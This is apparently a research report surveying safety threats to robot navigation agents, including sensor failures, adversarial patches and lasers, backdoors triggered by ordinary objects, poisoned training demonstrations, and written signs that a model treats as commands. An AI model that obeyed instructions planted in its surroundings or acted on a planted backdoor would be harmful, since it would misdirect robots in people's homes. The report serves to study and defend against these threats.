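# Safety risks facing embodied navigation agents: physical and model-based threats

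## How a navigation agent senses, decides and moves

An embodied navigation agent is a real or simulated robot that senses its surroundings and chooses movements to reach a goal. In object-goal navigation, the agent looks for a named kind of object, such as a chair, in an unfamiliar building. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the agent uses camera images to follow a route or reach a goal that a person has described in ordinary language. Researchers test agents on both tasks mainly in simulated homes, many built from scans of real ones, and less often on physical robots.

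A navigation agent is unsafe when it hits something, takes a wrong path or stalls. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) sorts the causes into two groups. Physical threats, such as a printed pattern or a change in lighting, enter through the surroundings or the sensor signal. Model-based threats, such as an injected command, lie in the navigation model itself. Both cause harm through the same repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and moving.

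### One trip to the kitchen

Suppose someone tells a household robot in the bedroom to go to the kitchen and stop by the sink. The robot starts with an observation, which consists of a colour image from its front camera and, on many machines, a depth image that gives the distance to each visible surface. The camera's view is narrow. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated benchmark whose camera covers 90 degrees, so each frame misses three quarters of the horizon.

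The robot uses the observation to estimate where it is and what surrounds it. Many robots use simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), software that builds a map and places the robot on it at the same time. Others keep only a memory of recent images instead of a map. Either method can produce a wrong estimate, because the robot has no source for its true coordinates in an unfamiliar house.

The agent then chooses an action. Krantz and colleagues allow four: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, and stop. The motors carry out the choice, the camera records an image from the new position, and the cycle repeats. A typical route takes about 55 of these actions. Some agents execute several actions before taking another image. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact agent that drives 1 m on a single decision when the route ahead looks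 clear. If a person steps into its path during that metre, the agent cannot change its decision until it takes the next image.

A trip ends properly only when the agent issues the stop action. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, asked for an explicit stop signal so that an agent could not earn credit for wandering past its goal. Knowing when to stop is a good part of the difficulty. When Karim and colleagues gave one trained model a perfect stop signal, its success rose from 53.6% to 72.5% of runs. When given correct directions, their movement rules reached the goal in 99.7% of runs. In simulation, nearly all of this agent's failures therefore came from its choices rather than from how it carried them out. A real robot has less margin for error because its wheels can slip and its motors can respond late.

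### Jumps between viewpoints and continuous movement

The early VLN benchmark Room-to-Room represents each building as panoramic photographs taken at about 117 fixed viewpoints, with links between neighbours. The agent picks a neighbouring viewpoint and the simulator shows the panorama from there. Each move is a jump of 2.25 m on average, with no travel through the space between.

Krantz and colleagues objected that the agent in this arrangement knows the passable routes in advance, travels perfectly between viewpoints and always knows its exact position. They created the R2R-CE dataset by converting the routes to continuous environments, where the agent moves in small steps through a 3D reconstruction. Routes that had taken four to six jumps now took about 56 actions, and the best agent they tried reached the goal in roughly a third of runs in unseen buildings.

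The important difference for safety is that an agent moving between fixed viewpoints cannot hit a table or get stuck in a corner, because the benchmark's makers checked that every link between viewpoints has a clear passage. Pham, Luong and Le (2026) point out in *Successful but Unsafe* that collisions were therefore never part of the task. An agent that moves continuously can run into furniture. An attack study that uses fixed viewpoints can show that an agent took the wrong route, but it cannot show a crash.

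### Scoring a run

Researchers call one attempt an episode. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within a set radius of the goal. R2R-CE uses a radius of 3 m. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022), which tested a robot in six homes, uses 1 m. Success rates based on different radii are not directly comparable.

A three-metre tolerance is generous indoors, because a robot can stop within it and still be on the wrong side of a door. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the robot's final position matched the wording of the instruction. On that stricter test, the success rate of their better system fell from 51% to 37%.

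Success weighted by path length (SPL) scales each success down for a detour. Anderson and colleagues defined it as

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. The maximum in the denominator keeps the score from passing 1 when an agent stops just inside the radius and so travels less than ℓᵢ.

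If the shortest path to a kitchen is 10 m, a robot that travels 16 m to reach it and stops there scores 10/16 = 0.625. A robot that fails scores 0, even if it followed the shortest path and stopped half a metre outside the success radius. Over these two episodes, the success rate is 50% and the SPL is 0.3125.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists several quirks of SPL. For example, turning on the spot does not lower the score, and a detour lowers it more on a short route than on a long one. A 6 m detour gives a score of 0.625 on a 10 m route and 0.83 on a 30 m route.

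The remaining distance to the goal distinguishes a near miss from a robot that stops at the other end of the house, but its definition varies. *TriHelper* (2024) subtracts the success radius and sets negative results to zero, whereas the navigation error in the survey by Wang, Sheng and colleagues is the whole distance. If a robot stops 5 m from a goal with a 3 m success radius, the remaining distance is 2 m by the first definition and 5 m by the second. Both use straight-line distance, although Anderson and colleagues recommended the shortest walkable path because a goal just behind a wall may be a long way off. None of these measures includes collisions.

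### Four designs and what each relies on

A modular agent splits the work among separate parts. In the version Gervet and colleagues tested, an object detector labels what the camera shows, depth readings place the labels on a top-down map, a learned component picks the most promising place to search, and a conventional planner plots a route around obstacles. The agent found its object in 90% of episodes in real homes, compared with 81% in simulation. It depends on the detector, the position estimate and above all the depth sensor. Most of the remaining errors came from bad depth readings, including those caused by reflections in mirrors and television screens.

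A policy trained end to end replaces these parts with one neural network that turns sensor images directly into movements. It learns from an expert's demonstrations, from trial and error with rewards, or from both, and it relies on new images resembling the training images. In the same six homes, the end-to-end policy succeeded in 23% of episodes, down from 77% in simulation. Gervet and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between simulated and real images. Their modular agent was less affected because its planner receives only the map, not raw pixels. In a smaller test in one home, the variant that did best in simulation failed all ten real episodes, while the one that did worst succeeded in three. Ten episodes are weak evidence, but the reversal is a reason not to rank agents by simulator scores.

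A planner built on a language model reasons in text before it moves. In *NavGPT* (2023), an early example, each prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4 contains navigation principles and the history of earlier steps, and the model writes out a thought before the next move. Newer models also accept images. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen general-purpose models with a front camera and the four basic actions, but no map, depth or collision signal. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 82–83% of 100 R2R-CE episodes, while a human tester with the same controls reached 94%. Optional tools for mapping and for proposing waypoints (intermediate points to steer for) raised the best result to 88%. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that some models had trained on the benchmark, and in trials on a physical robot the models showed a poor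 grasp of the robot's own body. Because the model in this design reasons from an accumulated record of text and images, the content of that record matters as much as the camera.

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. It is a single trained network, usually built on a model already trained on large collections of images and text, and it accepts freely worded instructions. *CorrectNav* (2025) uses only the instruction and video from one colour camera. Without a depth sensor, such a model is cheap to install, but it must infer from images alone how near an obstacle is. Wang, Sheng and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the camera records an obstacle from afar, the obstacle drops out of view as the robot approaches, and the model proceeds as if the floor were clear.

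JanusVLN, a model of this type, was tested for 100 episodes on a wheeled robot. Its success rate fell from 61% in simulation to 22% on the robot, and it collided in 51% of episodes. A second system, CLASH, which steers between waypoints on a map, succeeded in 51% of episodes and collided in 7%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the design, because CLASH also had a 360-degree camera and a laser scanner. CLASH is also not purely modular, since it uses a large vision-language model for some of its decisions. Real systems often mix the four designs and take on the dependencies of each part.

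### How one disturbed image spreads

Write V for the observation at some step and d for whatever disturbs it. The agent then receives

V' = V + d

which is the form Wang, Hu and Mu use, with a Greek delta for d. For a smudge on the lens, d is zero except in one patch of the image. For a frame that the camera loses and delivers as black, d = −V. The formula says nothing about intent, so a mirror can supply d as well as an attacker can. It covers only what the agent senses: a forged instruction or a tampered model needs no d at all.

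If the agent chooses the same command from V' as it would have from V, the disturbance has no effect. If the command changes from c to c', the next image changes too, even if d has returned to zero, because that image depends on the robot's next position, which depends on its current position and the command. The agent then chooses its following command from the changed image. For example, one wrong turn of 15 degrees followed by 4 m straight ahead puts the robot about a metre to the side of its intended line (4 × sin 15° ≈ 1.04), and the kitchen door may no longer be in the frame.

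This feedback can compound an error. Many navigation policies learn by imitating an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that after one mistake, the learner may encounter observations quite unlike those in the demonstrations and make more mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a worst-case bound. If the learner errs with probability ε at each of H steps, its expected loss relative to the expert can grow in proportion to εH². For 55 steps and a 1% error rate, εH² is about 30, whereas the expected total would be 0.55 if each error affected only its own step. Because the bound covers the worst case, it does not predict the loss in an ordinary house.

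VLN agents still succeed much less often once they stray from the route. For *MOON* (2026), a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the research institute CASIA restarted four trained agents at 915 moments when they had just strayed more than 2 m from the route. The agents reached the goal in 13.7% of cases, compared with 76.0% from midway points in episodes that never left the route. Some of that gap must come from selection, since agents stray more often in difficult episodes.

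A second test on the same agents avoids this problem because it changes only the memory. When the team erased the stored images just as an agent strayed, success from the same positions rose from 13.7% to 28.6%. Erasing them while the agent was on the route lowered success from 76.0% to 48.3%. The stored history apparently kept the agents going straight. Just after straying, they continued without turning in 48% of cases, while an expert would have done so in 2%. An error can therefore persist through the agent's memory as well as its position.

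The same feedback also makes recovery possible, because each new image gives the agent a chance to notice its mistake. A robot that finds a bathtub where the instruction promised a hallway can turn round. Training helps agents recover. Karim and colleagues let their agent navigate on its own, labelled the places it reached with the correct direction, and retrained it on these examples, which raised its success rate from 43.9% to 49.3%. *CorrectNav* also uses an agent's own failed runs to train it. In *Learning and Verifying Progress* (2026), an agent that has strayed returns to the last place it verified, looks all round and tries again.

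Recovery fails when the agent misjudges how far along the instruction it is. In an example from *Verify then Steer* (2026), an ambiguous "tan couch" leads the agent off its route, and it later stops indoors in response to a final instruction to wait outside the house. Assessing how dangerous a disturbance is therefore requires running the whole episode, not just measuring the disturbance's effect on one image.

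### White-box and black-box access

How an attacker finds a harmful d depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can use them to calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, then adjust d step by step until the command changes. With black-box access, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and must either submit inputs and watch the outputs, or compute d on a different model and hope that it also works on the target.

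The access an attacker can realistically get depends partly on how the agent's builders obtained the model. Karim and colleagues adapted Qwen3-VL-2B, whose parameters they could load and retrain on a single consumer graphics card, and an attacker can study the original model in the same way. Zhou and colleagues used most of their models through commercial services, which outsiders can only query. Black-box experiments come closer to showing what an outsider could do than white-box experiments, which tend to show what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

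Papers use the term "white-box" differently. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of disturbed images and instructions, calls an attack white-box when it inserts text into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's. Inserting text there does not require access to the model's parameters, so the benchmark's white-box results do not measure what an attacker with that access could do.

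## Classifying the threats: surroundings or model, accident or attack

A robot can make the same wrong turn because of a pattern on the wall, a dirty lens, a forged instruction or a flaw in training, and each cause needs a different remedy. Researchers therefore classify threats by cause, although they disagree about which feature of a cause matters most.

### Physical and model-based attacks

Wang, Hu and Mu presented a classification specifically for navigation agents at IJCAI 2025, a general conference on artificial intelligence. It divides threats into two groups by whether they target the agent's surroundings or the navigation model itself.

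Most of the physical attacks that Wang, Hu and Mu list use patches, which can be flat patterns, objects with an altered shape or surface, or textures that the attacker computes to work from many viewpoints. The rest use light, such as laser beams. Their light category also includes electromagnetic interference with a camera, although the attacker shines no light at the lens.

Model-based attacks include jailbreaks, which make a model carry out a request that its developers trained it to refuse, and backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a particular input. Attackers can also poison federated learning, in which several households train one navigation model together without sharing their raw data. Because nobody else sees a household's data, a malicious participant can manipulate its own data to influence the model that everyone receives.

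Wang, Hu and Mu also label each attack by attacker, access and technique. Their table has 17 entries from 16 papers. A model-based attack does not always require access to the model's internals. Five of the seven model-based entries are black-box, while the ten physical entries split evenly between white-box and black-box. An attacker may need the model's parameters to compute a pattern to tape to a cupboard, but may need only a voice to talk a robot into misbehaving.

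The attacker label is less informative. The survey does not define the label's two values, "user" and "third party", and it gives 12 of the 17 entries "user" alone. One of those 12 is clothing with a texture that hides its wearer from person detectors, and a passer-by could wear it as easily as the robot's owner could. A more useful label would separate people who are allowed to give the robot orders from people who are only in the same building.

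The technique label mixes different kinds of information. "3D-patch" describes what the attacker puts in the room, "federated learning" describes how developers trained the victim, and "reinforcement learning" describes how the attacker worked out what to do. This mixing causes one of the double entries discussed below.

Much of the evidence also comes from related fields, including camouflage for vehicles and attacks on robot arms. Only four of the 16 papers have navigation in their titles. The scheme is therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong for a navigation agent than for summarising what experiments on such agents have shown.

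### Four cases that strain the division

When an attack seems to belong in both classes, it helps to ask where the harmful input enters and where the fault lies.

Every successful attack exploits some weakness in the model, so deciding where the fault lies requires a convention. Even a patch works only because the vision network responds to patterns that people ignore. This report places the fault in the surroundings or the sensor signal if distorted input is enough to make a normally trained model misjudge what is around it. It places the fault in the model if someone planted the behaviour in training, if the model takes instructions from the wrong source, or if it errs on clear, undisturbed input.

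In *Consistent Attack* (2023), Ying and colleagues add the same pattern of pixel changes to each image the agent receives. Wang, Hu and Mu class this as a physical attack and label the technique "2D-patch", but the attacker has to alter the images between the camera and the model and doesn't need to place anything in the room.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead calls an attack digital if it changes pixel values and physical if it changes real things, such as road signs or light. By that definition the fixed pattern is digital. The digital attacks it lists include HitM, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, so the route is more than hypothetical.

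If "physical" covers the sensor signal as well as the surroundings, the fixed pattern can stay in the physical class, since it alters the images and not the model. The owner still needs to know which kind of physical attack it is, because searching the house would find nothing. The remedy is to secure the connection between the camera and the computer.

*Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2024) describes an attack using a laser that the attacker tunes by reinforcement learning. Wang, Hu and Mu list it twice in their table with the same description, once as a physical attack that uses light and once as a model-based attack that uses reinforcement learning. They introduce the model-based entry by observing that many navigation agents learn by reinforcement learning and are open to attacks that exploit it.

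In the case Li, Zheng and colleagues describe, though, the attacker trains a separate program to aim laser patterns at traffic signs in real time, with only black-box access to the image classifier under attack. The attack is physical because the light enters through the surroundings and the attacker doesn't alter the classifier's training. How the attacker calculates the pattern should not affect the class. If it did, every patch that an attacker computes from a model's parameters would count as model-based too.

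Suppose someone tapes up a written instruction for robots to wait in the hall, and a robot obeys it. The camera records the text accurately and the model reads it correctly, but the model wrongly treats it as a command. This attack fits both of Wang, Hu and Mu's definitions, because the attacker has changed the environment and supplied an input crafted to manipulate the model's decision.

Signs are hard to classify in other surveys too. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) discusses deceptive signs under visual perturbations, alongside pixel noise, even though it traces the weakness to the model's difficulty in telling a user's wishes from untrusted text in the scene. Li, Zheng and colleagues classify printed text that overrides a home robot's image recognition as a perception threat, but CHAI, an attack that optimises commands for a physical agent to follow, as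 a cognition threat.

By the convention above, a sign that the model follows as an instruction is a model-based threat, because it enters through the surroundings but exploits a fault in how the model handles instructions. To fix that fault, the model needs a rule about whose words count as instructions. A better camera would help a robot that misreads its surroundings, but here it would only make the sign easier to read.

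Li, Yin and colleagues describe GoBA, a backdoor attack on vision-language-action models in which a common physical object triggers the planted behaviour. The attacker plants it during training by adding misleading examples to the demonstrations. If the object is a vase, it enters the camera's view just as a patch would, but it has no unusual pattern for an inspector to find. Removing the vase restores normal behaviour only until the robot encounters a similar one.

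Wang, Hu and Mu class backdoors as model-based threats, including those that a scene triggers. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, class data poisoning as an exogenous vulnerability, one that originates outside the system. The two surveys are compatible because Xing and colleagues sort threats by origin, while Wang, Hu and Mu sort them by target. The target is the better guide when choosing a defence against the vase backdoor, because the defence has to examine the model or its training data.

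### Threats that need no attacker

All four of these threats are deliberate attacks. Wang, Hu and Mu include only such attacks in their two classes, even where their wording suggests a broader scope. They list changes in lighting as a physical threat, but the two papers they cite for it are the laser attack and a study of deliberate electromagnetic interference. They mention hallucination, in which a model describes something that isn't there, as an effect that attackers may exploit. But both problems can also occur without an attacker, as when a bulb fails in a corridor or a model hallucinates a doorway.

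The survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues also lists some accidents as attacks. One table has a "World Model Attack" heading that includes research on how often vision-language models hallucinate objects. Another table lists LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies lighting and camera position, among black-box attacks. Counting the entries in such tables therefore overestimates the amount of research on attacks.

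Xing and colleagues usefully classify accidents as well as attacks. Their exogenous class covers causes outside the system, including changing environments and attackers. Their endogenous class covers causes inside it, including sensor malfunctions, mechanical wear and design flaws. An inter-dimensional class covers combinations of the two, such as a cyberattack that exploits a software bug or humidity that makes hardware decay faster. However, external and internal causes are hard to separate. Xing and colleagues discuss sensor failures in self-driving cars under both exogenous and endogenous vulnerabilities, citing the same work each time.

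Intent affects how to interpret a test result. Suppose an agent fails under one lighting condition in a hundred. If the conditions in a home vary at random, the owner will see a failure about 1% of the time, but an attacker who controls the lamps can choose the bad condition on every trip. The average failure rate over ordinary episodes is therefore a fair estimate of the risk from accidents. For attacks, the worst case that an attacker could find and reproduce is more relevant.

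Intent also affects how much protection a spare sensor gives. A laser scanner doesn't need room light, so it can compensate for a camera in a dark corridor, but an attacker may target both sensors at once. Li, Zheng and colleagues review research on self-driving cars in which Cao and colleagues used 3D-printed objects to deceive cameras and laser scanners together. The objects evaded every detector tested that combined the two sensors.

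This report combines the two distinctions into a table with four cells. None of the surveys contains this table, although the scheme by Xing and colleagues is a close precedent.

| Where the fault lies | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings or sensor signal | A dim corridor hides a low table from the camera | Someone fixes an adversarial patch to a sofa, and the agent no longer recognises it |
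| Model | A language model plans a route through a doorway that it has imagined | Someone plants a backdoor in training, and the sight of a vase later sends the robot the wrong way |

The table's rows follow the convention for locating the fault, so the written sign goes in the lower right cell with the vase, and the laser and fixed pixel pattern go in the upper right with the patch. A broken camera goes in the upper left because it corrupts the signal but leaves the model unchanged. Xing and colleagues would call this fault endogenous because the camera is part of the robot.

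The columns describe causes, which a robot cannot always distinguish from what it senses. Li, Yin and colleagues describe an attack called AARONS, in which someone moves objects that an agent uses as landmarks to the feasible positions that will lead it furthest astray. A family that rearranges its living room can mislead the robot in the same way. In both cases the robot sees a real sofa, and the image does not show why it was moved. A defence against moved landmarks therefore has to work whatever the motive, for instance by checking a landmark against the rest of the map before relying on it.

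### Sorting by capability

Li, Zheng and colleagues organise more than 500 papers by the part of the agent that a threat affects. They arrange an agent's abilities in five layers. Perception is innermost, followed by cognition (understanding scenes and instructions), planning, and action and interaction. The outermost layer, which they call the agentic system, adds lasting memory, software tool use and self-modification. Each new ability gives attackers another target, and an error in an inner layer can spread to the layers outside it.

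Attacks on localisation show how this spread works. A patch can make mapping software wrongly match the robot's location to a place it has already mapped. The software then adjusts its position estimate to fit, which makes the estimate badly wrong. Even a planner that works perfectly will then plot a route from the wrong starting point. Classifying the attack by layer identifies the position estimate as the place to check, whereas the division between surroundings and model records only that a patch was involved.

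The layers also cover memory. A navigation agent may keep a record of rooms it has visited and consult it on later trips. If someone corrupts that record, the robot can repeat the same mistake for weeks. The record fits poorly in the four-cell table because it is neither part of the surroundings nor one of the model's trained parameters. Li, Zheng and colleagues treat memory poisoning as a separate threat.

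The drawback of classifying by layer is that it separates attacks with a common origin. Backdoors appear under perception, planning, and action and interaction, although the remedy in each case may begin with the training data. Similar attacks are also separated. Small changes to an image come under perception when they fool an object detector, but under planning when they steer a vision-and-language navigation system along a path the attacker chose. BadNAVer and PINA both aim harmful text at navigation agents, but BadNAVer comes under cognition and PINA under planning.

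Sorting threats by layer is most useful for deciding where in the agent to put checks. In a modular agent, a builder can compare the object detector's output with the depth readings, test the position estimate against the map, and inspect the planned route before the motors start. A vision-language-action model has fewer places for checks because one network turns images into movements. Li, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their action layer represents the whole system for such a model. Checks then have to go mainly before the network's input or after its output.

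### Sorting by time

Li, Yin and colleagues classify attacks and defences by whether they occur during training or at inference, when the finished model runs on the robot. Backdoors and other data poisoning are training-time attacks, while jailbreaks, patches, deceptive signs and moved landmarks are inference-time attacks.

This arrangement makes it clear that a robot can be compromised before it reaches the house, a danger that is easy to overlook in the other schemes. Companies often adapt an existing model by training it further on demonstrations, and they may pay an outside service to do this. As Li, Yin and colleagues explain, someone who submits poisoned demonstrations to such a service can embed harmful behaviour without access to the model's full set of parameters, and the robot's owner will not find the problem by inspecting the rooms or the instructions.

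Backdoors span both training and inference, because an attacker plants them during training and they take effect later. Li, Yin and colleagues list two of them, State Backdoor and SilentDrift, in their tables for both periods. They list GoBA only in the training table, although it too depends on an object that the robot encounters during operation. Defenders can therefore intervene at two points, by examining the data and the model before release and by watching for strange movements during operation.

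The time scheme does little to separate inference-time attacks by how they reach the agent. A spoken jailbreak, a pixel pattern and a displaced sofa all belong to that category, but defending against them means protecting the microphone, the camera link and the map respectively. The scheme's attack categories also leave out accidents, although some of the defences would help with those too. Safe-Night VLA, for example, trains a robot arm's model on thermal and depth images as well as colour ones, which gives it information that an ordinary camera lacks in the dark.

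Sorting threats by time is most useful for deciding who has to act. A developer can screen demonstrations, retrain a model or remove a learned association. The owner of a finished robot usually can't, and has to rely on restrictions and monitors that work while the robot runs. A training-time defence does not necessarily stop a training-time attack. Li, Yin and colleagues list ten training-time defences, most of which reward safer behaviour or learn from human corrections, but they describe none of them as searching demonstrations for planted triggers. One of the ten, VLA-Forget, tries to remove unwanted behaviour after training, but its user first has to know what to remove.

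Some run-time defences don't require a diagnosis. Li, Yin and colleagues describe filters that compare each proposed movement with the space around the robot and replace a dangerous command with the nearest safe one. Such a filter can stop a collision whether the cause was a dark corridor, a patch or a backdoor, as long as the robot's estimate of nearby obstacles is still accurate. In their outline of a combined system, the filter runs about 100 times a second, while a slower monitor that interprets the scene and the instruction runs about once a second. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel about a centimetre between the filter's checks and about a metre between the monitor's.

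The filter is fast because it checks only geometry. It may block a safe movement that passes close to an obstacle, and it cannot detect a wrong destination. If a forged instruction sends a robot to the wrong room, the robot can get there without touching anything, and the filter will allow every step. Preventing that error still requires finding out where the instruction came from.

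## Poor light, faulty sensors and unfamiliar wording

A movement filter's estimate of nearby obstacles can become inaccurate without any attacker, for instance when the robot comes to a glass door. People also word instructions differently from the examples in a model's training data.

### How colour images degrade

In dim light, less light reaches each pixel during an exposure. The camera can amplify the weak signal, which also amplifies its random noise, or it can keep the shutter open longer, which blurs the picture if the robot moves. Turning causes more blur than driving straight because the whole scene sweeps across the image. A camera that spreads a 79-degree view over 640 pixels has about eight pixels per degree. If the robot turns at 60 degrees a second during a 1/30-second exposure, the image smears across about 16 pixels.

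Dirt on the lens is too close to come into focus, so it appears as a blurry spot that hides the same part of every frame. Light from a bright window can scatter inside the lens and wash out part of the picture. When the camera or its cable drops a frame, the model receives a black image or a repeat of the last one.

Some of these faults do more harm than others. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *FlowDec*, applied 12 colour corruptions to NaVid, a vision-language-action model that navigates by colour video alone. It succeeded in 41.4% of episodes on undisturbed R2R-CE images, but in 29.8% with darkened images, 26.6% with motion blur, 21.4% with random pixel noise and 17.3% with fog. Zhang and Chen describe the effect of lighting and blur as minimal, and suggest that the training images already contained such variation. That description seems to understate the effect, since darkness reduced the model's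 successes by more than a quarter and motion blur by more than a third. On a second dataset, RxR-CE, motion blur lowered success only from 45.7% to 42.3%, so the damage also depends on the routes and instructions.

Success also depends on the image encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into features. *LCLA* (2026) compared three encoders in one test room. In very low light, success was 53.8% with CLIP, 64.6% with SigLIP and 70.9% with the newer SigLIP2. The paper concludes that stronger encoders are more robust. They succeeded more often at every light level tested, but each encoder's success rate in very low light was about 84–86% of its best rate under the other altered light levels. By that measure, stronger encoders improved performance generally but did not make the agent less sensitive to darkness.

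A model that stores earlier frames can still navigate when some of them are bad. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred a growing share of the stored images in the video-based model CorrectNav. Success fell from 56.0% to 50.0% when half the stored images were blurred, and to 35.8% when 90% were. A short burst of blur therefore need not make a run fail if the current view is clear. A dirty lens is worse because it affects the current view as well as the stored images.

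### How depth readings go wrong

Depth sensors measure distance in several ways, and each has its own weaknesses. An active-stereo camera projects an infrared pattern and works out distance from the pattern's position in two slightly different views. Small matching errors matter more at long range. For one such camera, the Intel RealSense D435, Tsai (2026), in *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, models the uncertainty at distance z, in metres, as

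σ(z) = 0.001063 + 0.0007278z + 0.003949z²

This gives an error of about 6 mm at 1 m and 10 cm at 5 m. Polished floors and glass cause much larger errors by redirecting the pattern, and sunlight can hide it from the camera. In Tsai's measurements, 1.2% of the camera's usable readings were wrong without glare, compared with 45.2% under severe glare.

A time-of-flight camera calculates distance from how long its own light takes to return. In multipath interference, some of the light bounces off a second surface on the way, so it arrives late and makes the first surface seem farther away. A 1 m detour adds 0.5 m to the distance calculated from that light, because the calculation assumes the light travelled straight out and back.

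Laser scanners also detect glass unreliably. The beam may pass through it, reflect away as from a mirror or return only weakly. According to *GlassGuard* (2026), the scanner may then miss the glass or record points where nothing exists. A robot with both a laser scanner and a depth camera can therefore still fail to detect a glass door reliably.

### From a wrong distance to a wrong map

A common way to build a map is to divide the floor into small square cells. Each depth reading gives a point in the room. If the robot could hit something at that point's height, the software marks the point's cell as an obstacle. It marks the cells between the sensor and the point as free.

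A distance reading that is too short puts a false obstacle on open floor, and one that is too long creates a false gap because the software marks the line of sight as clear through the real obstacle. For example, a glass door might stand 2 m from the robot, with a wall 3 m behind the door. If the sensor measures the distance to the wall, the software marks 5 m of clear floor, including the door's position. If the sensor returns nothing, the map cells may stay unknown, and the builder has to decide whether the robot may enter them.

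*Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows such a false gap in real data. The researchers scanned a campus lobby with a phone's depth sensor, built a map and used a planner to find a route. The planned route went through the glass doors. No robot drove it, so the test doesn't show whether a bumper or another sensor would have stopped the robot in time.

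Glare mostly caused false obstacles in Tsai's trials, in which a wheeled robot drove routes of about 10 m. With ordinary mapping software, the robot reached its goal in all 100 runs without glare, 75 of 92 under mild glare and 28 of 98 under severe glare. Under severe glare, about 43% of the map cells marked as obstacles were actually free, while 1.2% of real obstacle cells were marked free. The robot collided in 14 runs, so at least 56 of the 70 failures were stops or timeouts. The study covers one robot and one depth camera, and some of its error figures are identical in every run, which Tsai attributes to the controlled, repeated routes. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact rates.

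### NavTrust and its retention score

Early tests suggested that a depth sensor could largely protect a robot from bad colour images. In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach given coordinates in simulated flats, then corrupted their colour images. Simulated dirt and droplets on the lens lowered a colour-only agent's success from 98.8% to 33.6%. An agent that also had a depth sensor still succeeded in 98.9% of episodes, but its depth images stayed clean, so the experiment did not test what happens when the depth sensor fails.

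NavTrust, which Jiang and colleagues published in March 2026, corrupts colour images, depth images and instructions. It covers seven agents. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav follow written routes, while WMNav, VLFM, L3MVN and PSL look for objects. NaVid and Uni-NaVid use only colour images. ETPNav also uses depth images to predict waypoints and build a graph of places it can reach.

The eight colour corruptions are motion blur, defocus, low light with noise, low light without noise, lens flare, spatter, a foreign object in front of the lens, and blackouts. The four depth corruptions are Gaussian noise (a random error at each pixel), missing data, multipath interference and quantisation, which rounds distances to a limited set of values.

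NavTrust summarises the results with a performance retention score. For success rates, the score is

PRS = (1/K) × Σ SRₖ / SR₀

where K is the number of corruptions, SRₖ is the success rate under corruption k, and SR₀ is the rate on clean input. A second version replaces success rate with SPL. A score of 1 means that the agent kept all of its clean performance on average.

Two features of the score matter for safety. First, it is relative to the agent's success rate in clean conditions, so an agent that drops from 20% to 19% scores 0.95, while one that drops from 60% to 48% scores only 0.80. Second, it is an average, which can hide a collapse under one type of corruption. L3MVN succeeded in 50% of clean episodes but only 2% of those with Gaussian depth noise. Its depth score is still 0.56 because it succeeded in 25%, 34% and 51% of episodes under the other three depth corruptions.

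### Why VLFM survives bad colour and fails on bad depth

How robust VLFM looks depends on which sensor the test disturbs. It kept 94% of its original success rate across the colour corruptions, but under Gaussian depth noise its success rate fell from 50% to 0%.

VLFM uses depth data to build an obstacle map and find frontiers, the boundaries between known free floor and unexplored space. It then uses a vision-language model called BLIP-2 to judge from colour images which frontier is most likely to lead to the object. Jiang and colleagues credit BLIP-2's varied training data for the agent's tolerance of poor images. Using depth and colour for separate tasks probably helps too. If a blurred image makes VLFM rank the frontiers badly, it may search the bedroom before the kitchen, but it still has frontiers to explore, whereas bad depth data can remove the frontiers themselves.

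In *ERA*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this. They replaced VLFM's depth sensor with a model that predicts depth from colour images, with an average error of about 10%. The success rate fell from 68.2% to 10.8%. To find out why, they followed VLFM's path in 120 episodes and built two maps for each from the same camera positions, one with predicted depth and one with sensor depth. The map from predicted depth lost every frontier in 114 episodes, half of the time during the robot's first turn on the spot. In 108 episodes it enclosed the robot, typically in an area of 6.5 m². Neither problem occurred with sensor depth.

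The cause was a mapping rule that never removes an obstacle. Each view placed the same wall in a slightly different position, and VLFM kept all the versions. The wall grew thicker on the map until it blocked the doorway. VLFM then found no frontier and ended its search, so it never collected the views that could have corrected the map.

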